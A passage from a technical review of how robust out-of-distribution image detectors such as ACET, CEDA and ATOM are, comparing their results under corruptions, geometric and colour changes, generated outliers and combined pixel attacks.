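| Generated outliers | Every image that a given generator can produce |
| Attacks on normal inputs | ℓ∞ ball around a normal image |

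Generated outliers have no starting image, so the adversary searches the generator's whole range.

Even when a test states the set of allowed changes, its search may miss the worst one. To combine corruptions with PGD, Chen and colleagues start PGD from the corrupted version of each image that the detector scores as most normal. A different corruption might have been a better starting point, but trying all of them would take 75 PGD attacks per image. The resulting AUROC may therefore be too high.

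### The altered image must still be an outlier

If the adversary can turn an outlier into a genuine member of one of the classes, the detector is right to accept it. The set must therefore contain only outliers. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) defines an outlier as an image that the distribution of normal inputs cannot produce, and uses transformations that should preserve this property. Chen and colleagues call altered images "valid", but in their formula this only means that the pixel values are within the permitted range.

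The condition is easy to meet in some tests. Yoon and colleagues used house numbers and faces as outliers for CIFAR-10, and rotating or recolouring a house number does not turn it into an example of any CIFAR-10 class, such as a truck.

Handwritten letters are much harder outliers for a digit classifier. A "Z" with rounded corners is a 2, and a "q" with a straight tail is a 9. Even a shift alone can make a letter resemble a digit. Moving a "T" ten pixels to the right in a 28-pixel image puts its stem near the edge and cuts off most of the right half of the bar, which leaves something close to a 7. The shift limit that is harmless for house numbers and CIFAR-10 is therefore too large for letters and digits.

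If the adversary can turn five of the 26 letters into perfect digits, and all letters are equally common, even a flawless detector that accepts 95% of digits would accept at least 18% of the altered letters (5/26 × 0.95). Those images now show digits, so accepting them is correct, and an evaluator who counts them as detector errors is mistaking a fault in the test for a fault in the detector.

A slowly bending letter has no exact point at which it becomes a digit, so people have to judge the images that the attack finds. Discarding every success that they read as a digit isn't quite fair, because the adversary might have stopped earlier, at an image that still looked like a letter and also got past the detector. The error rate is optimistic if the discarded cases count as failures of the attack and pessimistic if they count as successes, so reporting both rates is more honest than choosing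 one. If the two are far apart, the evaluator should narrow the set of allowed changes or leave out the ambiguous letters.

For attacks on normal inputs the condition is reversed, and the altered image must still belong to its original class.

### How far ordinary changes reach

Raising the brightness by 50% changes a pixel from 0.6 to 0.9. If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white, shifting it by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1. The table compares these changes with three radii used to train ACET.

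| Change | Largest pixel change | Radii of 0.01 | Radii of 8/255 | Radii of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised by half, pixel at 0.6 | 0.3 | 30 | 9.6 | 1 |
| Shift by one pixel across a black and white edge | 1.0 | 100 | 31.9 | 3.3 |

At a radius of 0.01, a pixel of value 0.6 can brighten by at most 1.7% and stay inside the ball, an increase nobody would notice. The set used by Yoon and colleagues allows brightness increases of 50% and shifts of ten pixels in pictures 32 pixels wide.

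The ball differs from the other sets in the kinds of change it contains, as well as in these distances. A colour change in the table of families has four adjustable numbers and a geometric change has a few, while the ball lets the adversary choose 3,072 pixel values independently. The ball contains faint noise patterns that no change of brightness could produce. Training on either the ball or the colour changes therefore covers little of the other.

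The same is true of different norms. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 lets the adversary change one value by 0.5 or all 3,072 values by 0.009 each. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01 lets the adversary change every value by up to 0.01, so each ball contains images that the other excludes.

The size of a change to an input is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a detector to handle. A detector may handle a large change in brightness correctly and still fail on a tiny change that follows its gradient.

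### Measuring protection within one family

Enlarging the set of allowed changes can't raise the true worst-case AUROC, because if $\Omega_1(x)$ lies inside $\Omega_2(x)$ for every outlier, the highest confidence in $\Omega_2(x)$ is at least as high as in $\Omega_1(x)$. If the measured AUROC rises, the search for the highest confidence was worse on the larger set.

A drop in AUROC under a wider threat model is therefore no proof that ACET's protection has disappeared. A network without any protection would have dropped too. The fair baseline is the same model trained without the inner maximisation, with the same architecture, training outliers and λ, and attacked within the same set by an equally strong search:

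$$\text{gain}(\Omega) = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ACET}}(\Omega) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{CEDA}}(\Omega).$$

For example, if rotations lower ACET's AUROC from 95% to 60% and CEDA's from 95% to 30%, attacking the outliers in training has helped a lot, even though the detector may still be too weak to use. If both fall to 60%, it hasn't helped.

Yoon and colleagues tested ACET and CEDA networks for CIFAR-10 that Bitterwolf and colleagues had released. They group CEDA with the adversarially trained detectors, but it trains only on unaltered outliers, which is exactly what makes it a suitable baseline. Their ℓ∞ attack had a radius of 0.01 and used only the detector's scores, over 20,000 search steps. Bitterwolf and colleagues had used gradients at the same radius. With SVHN images as outliers, the AUROCs in per cent were:

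| Test | CEDA | ACET | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, Yoon and colleagues | 98.7 | 96.6 | −2.1 |
| Attack using scores only | 69.0 | 90.5 | 21.5 |
| Attack using gradients | 25.7 | 88.0 | 62.3 |

The gain is almost three times as large under the stronger attack, because the weaker one missed many of CEDA's failures. A small gain in a new family could mean that the protection doesn't carry over, or only that the search was too weak to find the baseline's failures. The gain is also uninformative when both detectors score close to 0 or 100%, though a smaller or larger set may then separate them.

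When no matched baseline exists, a network from another paper can serve as a rough one. Bitterwolf and colleagues' ACET network had an AUROC of 49.1% on SVHN at a radius of 0.03, which is about chance level. Chen and colleagues' Outlier Exposure network had an AUROC of 0.01% on SVHN at 8/255, about the same radius. The two networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the gain from ACET. It still suggests that ACET keeps a good deal of protection beyond its training radius, though not enough for a useful detector.

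### A ball shaped by the data

Meinke and Hein tested ACET under a different norm. They considered ordinary ℓ2 distance a poor measure of how much two images differ, and used a Mahalanobis-type distance instead:

$$d(x, y) = \lVert C^{-1/2}(x - y) \rVert_2$$

$C$ is the covariance matrix of the normal images, which describes how their pixel values vary together. A change is small under this distance if normal images often differ from each other in that way.

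If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance is 1.9 in the direction that raises both equally and 0.1 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. Within the ball, the adversary can then go $\sqrt{1.9/0.1} \approx 4.4$ times as far in the first direction as in the second. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so this ball is an ellipsoid that allows much larger smooth changes than pixel-level noise. Meinke and Hein limited the stretching by raising very small eigenvalues of $C$ to a millionth of the largest, which makes the longest axis at most 1,000 times the shortest.

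They drew 200 images of uniform noise for each collection and put a ball around each one. The radius was the largest at which their method, which adds density models to the network, provably kept the confidence at or below 1.1 times its minimum. This choice of radius guaranteed low confidence for their own method, but they tested all other methods on the same balls. The attack ran 500 PGD steps from each of 50 random starts.

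Meinke and Hein also checked that none of the balls contained a training or test image. That is a sensible minimum check of validity, though a ball could still contain a truck image that isn't in the dataset.

They trained two versions of ACET. One used uniform noise attacked within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, close to the original recipe, and the other used Tiny Images. Without an attack, both separated uniform noise from normal images perfectly on all five collections. Under attack, the AUROCs in per cent were as follows (FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing):

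| Normal data | Plain | Outlier Exposure, Tiny Images | ACET, ℓ∞-attacked noise | ACET, Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 | 35.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.0 | 35.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 14.6 | 95.8 |

The noise-trained version did far worse on the three colour collections, although the attack started from the kind of image used to train that version. Meinke and Hein explain that the Mahalanobis-type balls are quite large and overlap little with the ℓ∞ balls. Some of the adversarial images were far from the original noise. The range of images the attack could reach apparently mattered more than its starting point.

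On these three collections, the noise-trained version still beats the plain network by between 5 and 36 points. There is no CEDA network trained on the same noise, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of that gain comes from attacking the noise in training. The original noise-trained networks had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the same three collections under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.3, so very little of that robustness seems to remain when the norm changes.

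The Tiny Images version beats Outlier Exposure, a close baseline, by more than 93 points on each colour collection. This success is harder to interpret because Meinke and Hein don't state which norm they used in the training attack. If they used the Mahalanobis-type distance, the high scores show robustness to a kind of attack seen in training. If they used ℓ∞, the scores show that using photographs as training outliers can extend the protection to another norm.

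### Attacking both kinds of input at 8/255

A wider threat model can also let the adversary alter both normal inputs and outliers in the same test. Suppose a normal image has a score of 0.9 and an outlier has a score of 0.5, and an attack can move each score by 0.3. If the attack only raises the outlier to 0.8 or only lowers the normal image to 0.6, the normal image still scores higher, but if it does both, the outlier scores higher.

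*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) ran this test with PGD on the detector's own score. The attack radius was 8/255, as in the defences' training, so the test doesn't measure robustness to larger radii. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight outlier collections, with confidence as the score. "Adversarial" means training on attacked normal images. HAT is a variant that loses less accuracy, and OSAD adds denoising layers and a reconstruction task.

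| Training | Unaltered | Normal inputs attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked | Both attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (vision transformer) | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 | 39.4 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 | 54.1 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 15.4 | 34.7 |
| Adversarial, with unaltered outliers (AOE) | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 | 51.4 |
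| Adversarial, with attacked outliers (ALOE) | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 | 37.3 |

Every earlier method did worse than guessing when both kinds of input were attacked at 8/255. Using other detection scores didn't change this, and the best result was 41.5%, for HAT. Only ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, stayed above 50%, at 69.3%. They attacked the earlier methods with only 10 steps and ATD with 100, but a stronger attack on the earlier methods could only have lowered their results further.

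Some defences do better against more limited attacks. Three of those in the table stay slightly above 50% when the adversary alters only outliers, and two do so even when it alters both inliers and outliers within half the radius.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider it more realistic to attack one kind of input at a time. With a threshold fixed in advance, tampering with normal images doesn't help an outlier pass. The combined test matters mainly if the developer wants to lower the threshold so that tampered normal images still pass, because altered outliers then need a lower score to pass too.

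ALOE trains on attacked outliers and AOE does not, so comparing them comes close to the matched comparison described above. When only outliers are attacked at test time, ALOE gains just 1.1 points over AOE on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 it is 4.2 points worse. ACET's gain over CEDA was much larger, perhaps because CEDA has no adversarial training, whereas AOE already trains on attacked normal images. Other differences in how AOE and ALOE were trained may also have contributed.

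One of the outlier collections doesn't meet the validity condition, because it consists of photographs of birds and "bird" is a CIFAR-10 class. Azizmalayeri and colleagues treat these photographs as outliers that resemble normal data, but a detector that accepts them as normal is correct. Leaving them out would raise HAT's best result only from 41.5% to about 43%, so the conclusion stands.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues didn't test ACET, but they cite it as a method that doesn't consider attacks on normal inputs. The most similar method they tested is ATOM, which also attacks only outliers in training. Under a 100-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% with normal inputs attacked, 44.7% with outliers attacked and 6.7% with both attacked.

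The 44.7% is much lower than the 83.8% that Chen and colleagues measured for ATOM at the same radius, with as many steps and more restarts. The two tests used different outliers, which could explain much of the gap. In Chen and colleagues' 40-step test, ATOM's AUROC ranged from 68.4% on one collection of scenes to 99.5% on another.

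## Testing with corruptions, transformations and generated outliers

An adversary who can only apply photo filters and read the detector's scores can already get many outliers accepted. Chen and colleagues measured this by scoring all 75 corrupted versions of each outlier and keeping the one that the detector scored as most normal. This gives the exact worst case for this set, and because the search doesn't use gradients, vanishing gradients can't make the detector look more robust than it is. The training outliers had been cropped and flipped but never corrupted, so the test measures how well the protection extends to changes that weren't used in training.

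Their combined attack adds 40 PGD steps from that version, within a radius of 8/255.

### Corruptions alone

The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted (FPR at 95% TPR), averaged over six outlier collections. The networks are DenseNets trained with Tiny Images as outliers. Like ACET, ATOM attacks outliers during training, but it first selects hard ones.

| Normal data | Method | Unaltered | Corrupted | ℓ∞ attack | Combined |
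|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 3.66 | 56.25 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 12.28 | 66.93 | 74.45 | 96.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 | 38.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 49.21 | 99.96 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 50.93 | 99.53 | 76.27 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30 | 93.15 | 38.72 | 93.44 |
| SVHN | Outlier Exposure | 0.60 | 23.44 | 69.36 | 99.65 |
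| SVHN | ACET | 0.49 | 17.03 | 29.33 | 99.85 |
| SVHN | ATOM | 0.07 | 5.47 | 7.02 | 96.33 |

On CIFAR-10, corruptions alone raise ACET's error from 12.28% to 66.93%. Outlier Exposure, which never trains on attacked outliers, has a lower error of 56.25% under corruptions. On CIFAR-100, both methods accept almost every outlier.

Training on outliers, with or without an attack, helps against corruptions. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's confidence had an AUROC of 58.4% on the corrupted outliers, compared with 88.4% for ACET and 90.7% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 30.0%, 54.2% and 45.0%.

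The detector does worse partly because the adversary gets 75 tries. If each version of an outlier had a 1% chance of passing, independently of the others, then $1 - 0.99^{75}$, or about 53%, of the outliers would have at least one version that passes. Versions of the same picture aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a detector can have a low error rate on randomly corrupted outliers and still fail this test. The average over corruptions is the better measure if the concern is a dirty lens, while the worst case is appropriate if someone can submit the same picture many times.

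### Whether attacks in training help against corruptions

Chen and colleagues also repeated the comparison with a different architecture and a different set of training outliers. These are the percentages of corrupted outliers accepted, with Outlier Exposure before the slash and ACET after it:

| Network and training outliers | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Tiny Images | 23.4 / 17.0 | 56.3 / 66.9 | 100.0 / 99.5 |
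| DenseNet, ImageNet-RC | 15.8 / 29.0 | 49.8 / 53.9 | 86.8 / 81.6 |
| WideResNet, Tiny Images | 22.0 / 18.1 | 56.0 / 35.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 |

ACET is better in six of the nine cases and worse in three, with differences ranging from 20 points fewer to 13 points more. Each figure comes from a single training run. Outlier Exposure also isn't an exact baseline, because it used a λ of 0.5 instead of 1 and twice as many outliers per normal image. These results alone don't show whether ACET's attack helps against corruptions.

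Chen and colleagues also trained ATOM without the attack on outliers, which allows a closer comparison. Adding the attack lowered the share of corrupted outliers accepted from 30.6% to 25.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.2% to 93.2% on CIFAR-100. For outliers under the ℓ∞ attack, it lowered the share accepted by 79 and 61 points. So some of the benefit may carry over to corruptions, but not much. Selecting hard outliers mattered more, since adversarial training on randomly chosen outliers produced a CIFAR-10 model that accepted 42.3% of corrupted outliers.

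### The combined attack

Testing corruptions and the ℓ∞ attack separately can make a detector look much more robust than it is, as the SVHN rows of the first table show. ACET accepts 17.03% of corrupted outliers and 29.33% of those under the ℓ∞ attack. When the adversary uses both, ACET accepts 99.85%, and its AUROC falls to 5.1%.

On CIFAR-10, ACET also accepts nearly every outlier at the usual threshold under the combined attack, but its AUROC is 53.7%, far above Outlier Exposure's 0.2%. About half of the normal images still score higher than a typical attacked outlier, so ACET's training has kept the attack from reaching the very top of the confidence range.

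ACET does much better with ImageNet-RC as the training outliers. Under the combined attack, it accepts 30.6% of outliers on SVHN, 55.2% on CIFAR-10 and 82.0% on CIFAR-100. Each rate is within two points of its result for corruptions alone, so the added PGD steps had almost no effect. Outlier Exposure with the same training outliers accepts at least 98.8% on all three. This is the best evidence in these experiments that ACET's protection can hold around images well outside its training balls, but the protection depends on the choice of training outliers.

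The PGD part of this test used only 40 steps. Chen and colleagues ran a stronger version, with 100 steps and five restarts, on the Tiny Images networks. It raised ACET's error by no more than 0.2 points, because the error was already close to its maximum. They don't report results of the stronger version for the ImageNet-RC networks, where it could have made more difference.

The combined attack can also be weaker than the plain ℓ∞ attack. On shrunken LSUN images, ATOM's AUROC was 71.8% under the ℓ∞ attack and 75.2% under the combined one. The combined attack starts every candidate with some corruption, so its set of candidates leaves out the original image and the ℓ∞ ball around it. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and keep the more successful result for each outlier.

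### Searching continuous transformations

An evaluator can easily try all 75 corruptions, but has to search over rotation angles and colour settings because they are continuous. Yoon and colleagues describe each family of changes by a *generator* $g$, a function that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. The *variation model* is the set of all images $g$ can produce.

They used three variation models. The affine model alters a given outlier using five numbers for the geometric changes listed earlier, and the colour model does so using four numbers for the colour changes. For the third, they trained StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates images, once on SVHN's house numbers and once on CelebA's celebrity faces. It makes a new image from 64 numbers, so this search doesn't start from any particular test image. CIFAR-10 was the normal data throughout.

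Let $f$ be a detector score that is high for outliers and low for normal images. The adversary wants the $z$ with the lowest $f(g(z))$. This score can have many local minima, and in the example that Yoon and colleagues show, a search that adjusted one number at a time got stuck in one. They instead drew samples from a probability distribution that favours images the detector accepts:

$$p_f(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{f(g(z))}{T}\right)$$

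The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the distribution concentrates on low scores. They rescaled $f$ to have a standard deviation of 1 on normal images and set $T = 1$, so an image whose score is three standard deviations lower has $e^3$, or about 20, times the density.

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm draws samples from such a distribution with a random walk:

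1. Start from a random $z$.
2. Propose a nearby point $z'$ by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Compute the detector's score for the new image $g(z')$.
4. Move to $z'$ if the score is lower. If it is higher, move there only with some probability, and otherwise stay at $z$.
5. Repeat for 2,000 steps, and keep the image with the lowest score along the way.

The occasional moves to a higher score let the walk escape from local minima. The attack needs only the detector's scores, not gradients, but Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 walks for each test, which takes 10 million scores. By their timings, ACET scores 10,000 images in 1.8 seconds, so the scoring would take half an hour, plus the time to generate the images. CSI, a much slower detector, would need about three days.

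### The acceptance rule

The probability in step 4 follows from the distribution. For the walk to sample from $p_f$, moves from $z$ to $z'$ must be as frequent as moves back once the walk has settled. The proposals are symmetric, so this requires

$$p_f(z)\,A(z \to z') = p_f(z')\,A(z' \to z),$$

where $A$ is the probability of accepting a proposed move. The Metropolis rule satisfies this condition by setting $A(z \to z') = \min\{1, p_f(z')/p_f(z)\}$. Inserting the formula for $p_f$ gives

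$$A(z \to z') = \min\left\{1, \exp\left(\frac{f(g(z)) - f(g(z'))}{T}\right)\right\}.$$

The constant $Z$ cancels, so nobody has to compute it. If a move lowers the score from 2 to 1, the exponential is $e$, and the walk always accepts the move. It accepts the reverse move with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 37%.

In the appendix by Yoon and colleagues, the exponent is the new energy minus the old one. This sign seems to be reversed, because their energy is the detector score, and a walk that followed the printed rule would drift towards the images that the detector rejects most strongly. It is probably a misprint, since their search clearly found images that detectors accept. For instance, the AUC of one detector, NAE, fell from 0.935 on real house numbers to 0.005 on generated ones. A reimplementation would need the derived form, which has the opposite sign.

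The appendix also has the search return the last image of each walk, whereas the main text describes keeping the one with the lowest score. Keeping the lowest-scoring image makes the attack at least as strong as returning the last one.

### ACET beside CEDA

Yoon and colleagues conclude that training for robustness against one threat model does not necessarily improve robustness against others. Among their evidence is the vulnerability to affine changes of GOOD, ACET and CEDA, which they describe as trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. GOOD is the provable method of Bitterwolf and colleagues. But CEDA is the matched baseline without an attack in training, so setting it beside ACET is a better test of that conclusion. The AUCs were:

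| Test | SVHN, CEDA | SVHN, ACET | Gain | CelebA, CEDA | CelebA, ACET | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.987 | 0.966 | −0.021 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.005 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.01 | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.215 | 0.878 | 0.952 | 0.074 |
| Affine changes | 0.636 | 0.753 | 0.117 | 0.343 | 0.593 | 0.250 |
| Colour changes | 0.912 | 0.868 | −0.044 | 0.908 | 0.904 | −0.004 |
| Generated outliers | 0.435 | 0.425 | −0.010 | 0.636 | 0.631 | −0.005 |

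Affine changes damage ACET a lot, but CEDA much more. On faces, ACET's gain over CEDA is more than three times as large under affine changes as under the ℓ∞ attack, although the ℓ∞ gain is probably underestimated because that attack didn't use gradients. The training attack therefore seems to have helped against changes it never included, though ACET's AUC of 0.593 is too low for a usable detector.

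Both networks handle colour changes fairly well, and ACET has no advantage. On house numbers its deficit is 0.044, about twice its deficit on the unaltered images. The colour result therefore supports the conclusion of Yoon and colleagues better than the affine result does.

Each column describes one network from one training run, and other networks can differ by as much as these gains. The Outlier Exposure network in the same study has a different architecture and was trained without any attack. Under affine changes, it had an AUC of 0.751 on house numbers, equal to ACET's, and 0.678 on faces, higher than ACET's. Several training runs of ACET and CEDA would be needed to tell how much of the affine gain is reliable.

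### Generated outliers and the worst image found

ACET and CEDA have almost the same AUC on generated outliers but differ sharply in *MinRank*. This is the number of the 10,000 normal test images that the detector scores as more normal than the most normal-looking outlier from 1,000 walks. A perfect detector has a MinRank of 10,000. At a MinRank of 0, the detector scores that outlier as more normal than every normal test image.

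| Outliers | CEDA | ACET | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, unaltered | 3,348 | 3,414 | 5,636 |
| SVHN, generated | 0 | 1,304 ± 74 | 1,774 ± 102 |
| CelebA, unaltered | 3,200 | 4,845 | 5,217 |
| CelebA, generated | 0 | 2,917 ± 158 | 1,947 ± 161 |

The two measures give different results because they measure different things. With affine changes, each walk searches for the worst version of one outlier. With generated outliers, every walk searches the same set of images, so a perfect search would always end at the same worst image. All outliers would then have the same score, and the AUC would be MinRank divided by 10,000. Based on the worst images actually found, the AUC would be 0.13 for ACET on house numbers and 0.29 on faces, and 0 for CEDA on both.

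The measured AUCs are far higher, so most walks stopped well short of the worst image. These AUCs reflect how far a typical walk gets in 2,000 steps. MinRank is more relevant for an adversary who can run many walks, because that adversary needs only one good image. ACET does much better than CEDA on MinRank.

ACET is still not good enough for practical use. To reject the worst generated house number, it would also have to reject 87% of normal images, and to reject the worst generated face, 71%. Even on unaltered outliers the figures are as high as 66% and 52%, because MinRank depends on the single worst image in thousands.

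CEDA's score of 0 may also be due to a single image of noise. Yoon and colleagues found that the search sometimes made StyleGAN2 produce noise instead of a realistic picture, which didn't happen when they sampled from it in the usual way. They kept these failures because noise is clearly not a CIFAR-10 image. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already found CEDA weaker than ACET on noise. Publishing the MinRank separately for realistic images would show whether noise explains the score. Like CEDA, the Outlier Exposure network was trained without an attack, and its MinRank on house numbers is higher than ACET's.

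### Detectors with other strengths

Yoon and colleagues tested more than a dozen detectors. The table gives the AUC for four others, with the result for images of house numbers before the slash and the result for faces after it. CSI trains on normal images alone, without class labels, and scores an input by its features.

| Test | Outlier Exposure | GOOD | ATOM | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.997 / 0.992 | 0.943 / 0.939 | 0.996 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 0.890 |
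| ℓ∞, radius 0.01 | 0.566 / 0.593 | 0.714 / 0.852 | 0.992 / 0.992 | 0.630 / 0.463 |
| Affine changes | 0.751 / 0.678 | 0.565 / 0.580 | 0.908 / 0.867 | 0.940 / 0.892 |
| Colour changes | 0.953 / 0.916 | 0.664 / 0.664 | 0.974 / 0.976 | 0.992 / 0.855 |
| Generated outliers | 0.620 / 0.736 | 0.515 / 0.570 | 0.616 / 0.771 | 0.893 / 0.484 |

No detector does well on every test. GOOD's provable guarantee covers only small ℓ∞ changes, and colour changes lower its AUC to 0.664, well below those of ACET and CEDA.

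ATOM holds up best overall. It keeps an AUC of at least 0.867 in every test except the one with generated outliers, and it leads ACET in all of them. But its MinRank falls from 6,203 to 1,522 on house numbers and from 7,517 to 1,240 on faces. On faces, this is less than half ACET's 2,917.

CSI is the best detector for house numbers under every change except the ℓ∞ attack. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this is because its training uses transformations similar to those in the test. If so, its results for affine and colour changes, like ACET's for ℓ∞ attacks, measure robustness to changes similar to those seen in training. On faces, CSI's AUC starts lower and falls below 0.5 for generated images, so good performance on one outlier dataset is weak evidence of good performance on another.

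CSI's AUC on faces rises slightly under affine changes, from 0.890 to 0.892. A full search for the worst affine change should not raise the AUC, because the set includes the unchanged image. Either the search found almost no harmful changes, or the two figures come from different samples of faces.

The images each attack found were often strange in a consistent way. ACET tended to accept generated faces with a certain expression. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance accepted pink or cyan images, and another called SSD repeatedly accepted photographs of white blonde women. An evaluator who looks only at the AUC would miss these patterns, which could matter a great deal in applications that handle pictures of people.

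Detectors of the same type also share weaknesses. GOOD, ACET, CEDA and Outlier Exposure all use a classifier's confidence, and images that fooled one often fooled the others. Outlier Exposure and CSI work on different principles, and each detected the images on which the other did worst. Using both might therefore be safer than using either alone, though an adversary could search for images that fool both.

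### What limits these results

Some of the AUCs under attack are probably well above the true worst case. The attack walked at random through 64 dimensions, but StyleGAN2 and the classifiers are differentiable, so an adversary with full access could follow gradients through both. The ℓ∞ attack without gradients had already missed many of CEDA's failures. A stronger search could change the smaller differences between detectors.

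House numbers and faces are very unlike the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so tests on them don't show how ACET would handle transformed or generated pictures closer to the normal classes, such as animals that CIFAR-10 doesn't include.

Yoon and colleagues used public networks for most of the classifiers, including ACET. They tried to train detectors with replacements for Tiny Images but couldn't match the originals. A developer who trains ACET on other outliers may therefore get quite different results, as the ImageNet-RC experiments also suggest.

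### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Many newer detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned images to represent matching images and text similarly. A developer can describe the normal classes in words instead of training a classifier. The detector compares an image with prompts such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and "an unrelated object" for everything else. It gives a high score if one class prompt fits much better than the rest.

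In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a detector based on a vision-language model, with ImageNet as the normal data. It averaged 92.6% AUROC on four unaltered outlier datasets. When they applied noise and blur of increasing strength, the AUROC hardly changed for most kinds of corruption. Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white, caused a larger but often still moderate drop.

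This is encouraging, but the test is much easier than the one with 75 corruptions. Lee and colleagues applied each corruption to every image instead of searching for the one that worked best on each outlier. They also corrupted the normal images, not just the outliers. If a blur lowers the scores of normal images from 0.9 to 0.7 and those of outliers from 0.5 to 0.4, the AUROC stays perfect, but a threshold of 0.8 chosen on sharp images would reject every normal image. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which proposes a detector that adapts to shifted data, also corrupts both kinds of image, using 15 corruptions at the highest strength. The harder test would be straightforward to run on a vision-language detector, because choosing the worst of 75 versions of each outlier requires only the detector's scores.

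Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues found that the AUROC tended to fall as the wording of the class prompts moved further from the original, with a correlation of about −0.42. They describe the text side as vulnerable to attack, but their experiments had no adversary and varied only the phrasing, length and vocabulary of the prompts. Someone who can submit only images can't change the prompts, so in that setting the wording is mainly a choice for the developer to validate.

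Other recent tests change the normal images rather than the outliers, and they differ on what the detector should do. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines CLIP with other classifiers, adds corrupted, restyled and more difficult pictures to the normal test images, and the detector should accept them. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) also shifts the style of the normal images. This markedly reduced the performance of MCM, a detector that uses only the names of the normal classes. NegLabel, which also uses labels from outside those classes, did much better than MCM.

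By contrast, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats such shifted images as inputs to detect, because the classifier may be unreliable on them. Adversarial and generated shifts were among the hardest for detectors added to an existing network. *TASTE* (2026) similarly tests whether a detector can flag CIFAR-10 images after corruption, rotation, shifting or scaling. Flagging a foggy photograph of a truck would therefore count as a success in one benchmark and a failure in another. Neither convention tests whether a detector accepts a foggy outlier, which is what matters for ACET.

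*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture but different training. Some of the networks were adversarially trained on normal images. The outliers included digits, clothing and artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures, but no adversary chose among them. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the standard one, and within that range of accuracy, less accurate networks tended to detect outliers less well. Robustness to attacks on normal images therefore doesn't seem to improve detection of unattacked outliers.

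When researchers test detectors against an adversary, they still usually use small ℓ∞ changes. Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS in 2026 only against such attacks and left corruptions, changes of meaning and generated images to future work.

Image generators have improved a lot since StyleGAN2, and some tools for a stronger test already exist. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, to turn normal images into outliers close to the detector's boundary. The method adjusts the noise over a few rounds, using a detector's energy score as the loss. It is meant to make training data, but an evaluator could use the same loop to search for outliers that a finished detector accepts. Because the method starts from normal images, a person would have to check that the original object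 has disappeared.

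## Why protection against one attack family may not carry over

ACET's outlier loss depends only on images inside the balls around its training outliers, so any protection outside them is a side effect. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, this side effect seemed to help against rotations and shifts but not colour changes. How much it helps could depend on how the network behaves outside the balls, how informative the training outliers are, or which image features make the network confident.

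### What low confidence in a small ball implies

In the earlier linear example, an adversary who can change each input value by up to $\varepsilon$ can raise the logit difference $g(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$ by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Suppose training cuts $\sum_i |w_i|$ from about 307 to 20. For an outlier with $g(z) = 0$, an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can then raise $g$ by at most 0.2, so the confidence stays at or below 0.55.

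Brightening every pixel by 0.3 changes $g$ by $0.3 \sum_i w_i$, without the absolute values. If all weights are positive, $g$ rises by 6 and the confidence reaches 0.998. If the positive and negative weights cancel, $g$ doesn't change. ACET's loss is the same for both classifiers, because their highest confidence inside the ball is the same.

The table compares three classifiers with a summed weight size of 20. The outlier is a uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5.

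| Weights | ℓ∞ ball, radius 0.01 | Brightness raised by 0.3 | ℓ2 ball, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, same sign | 0.55 | 0.998 | 0.545 |
| Equal size, half of them negative | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
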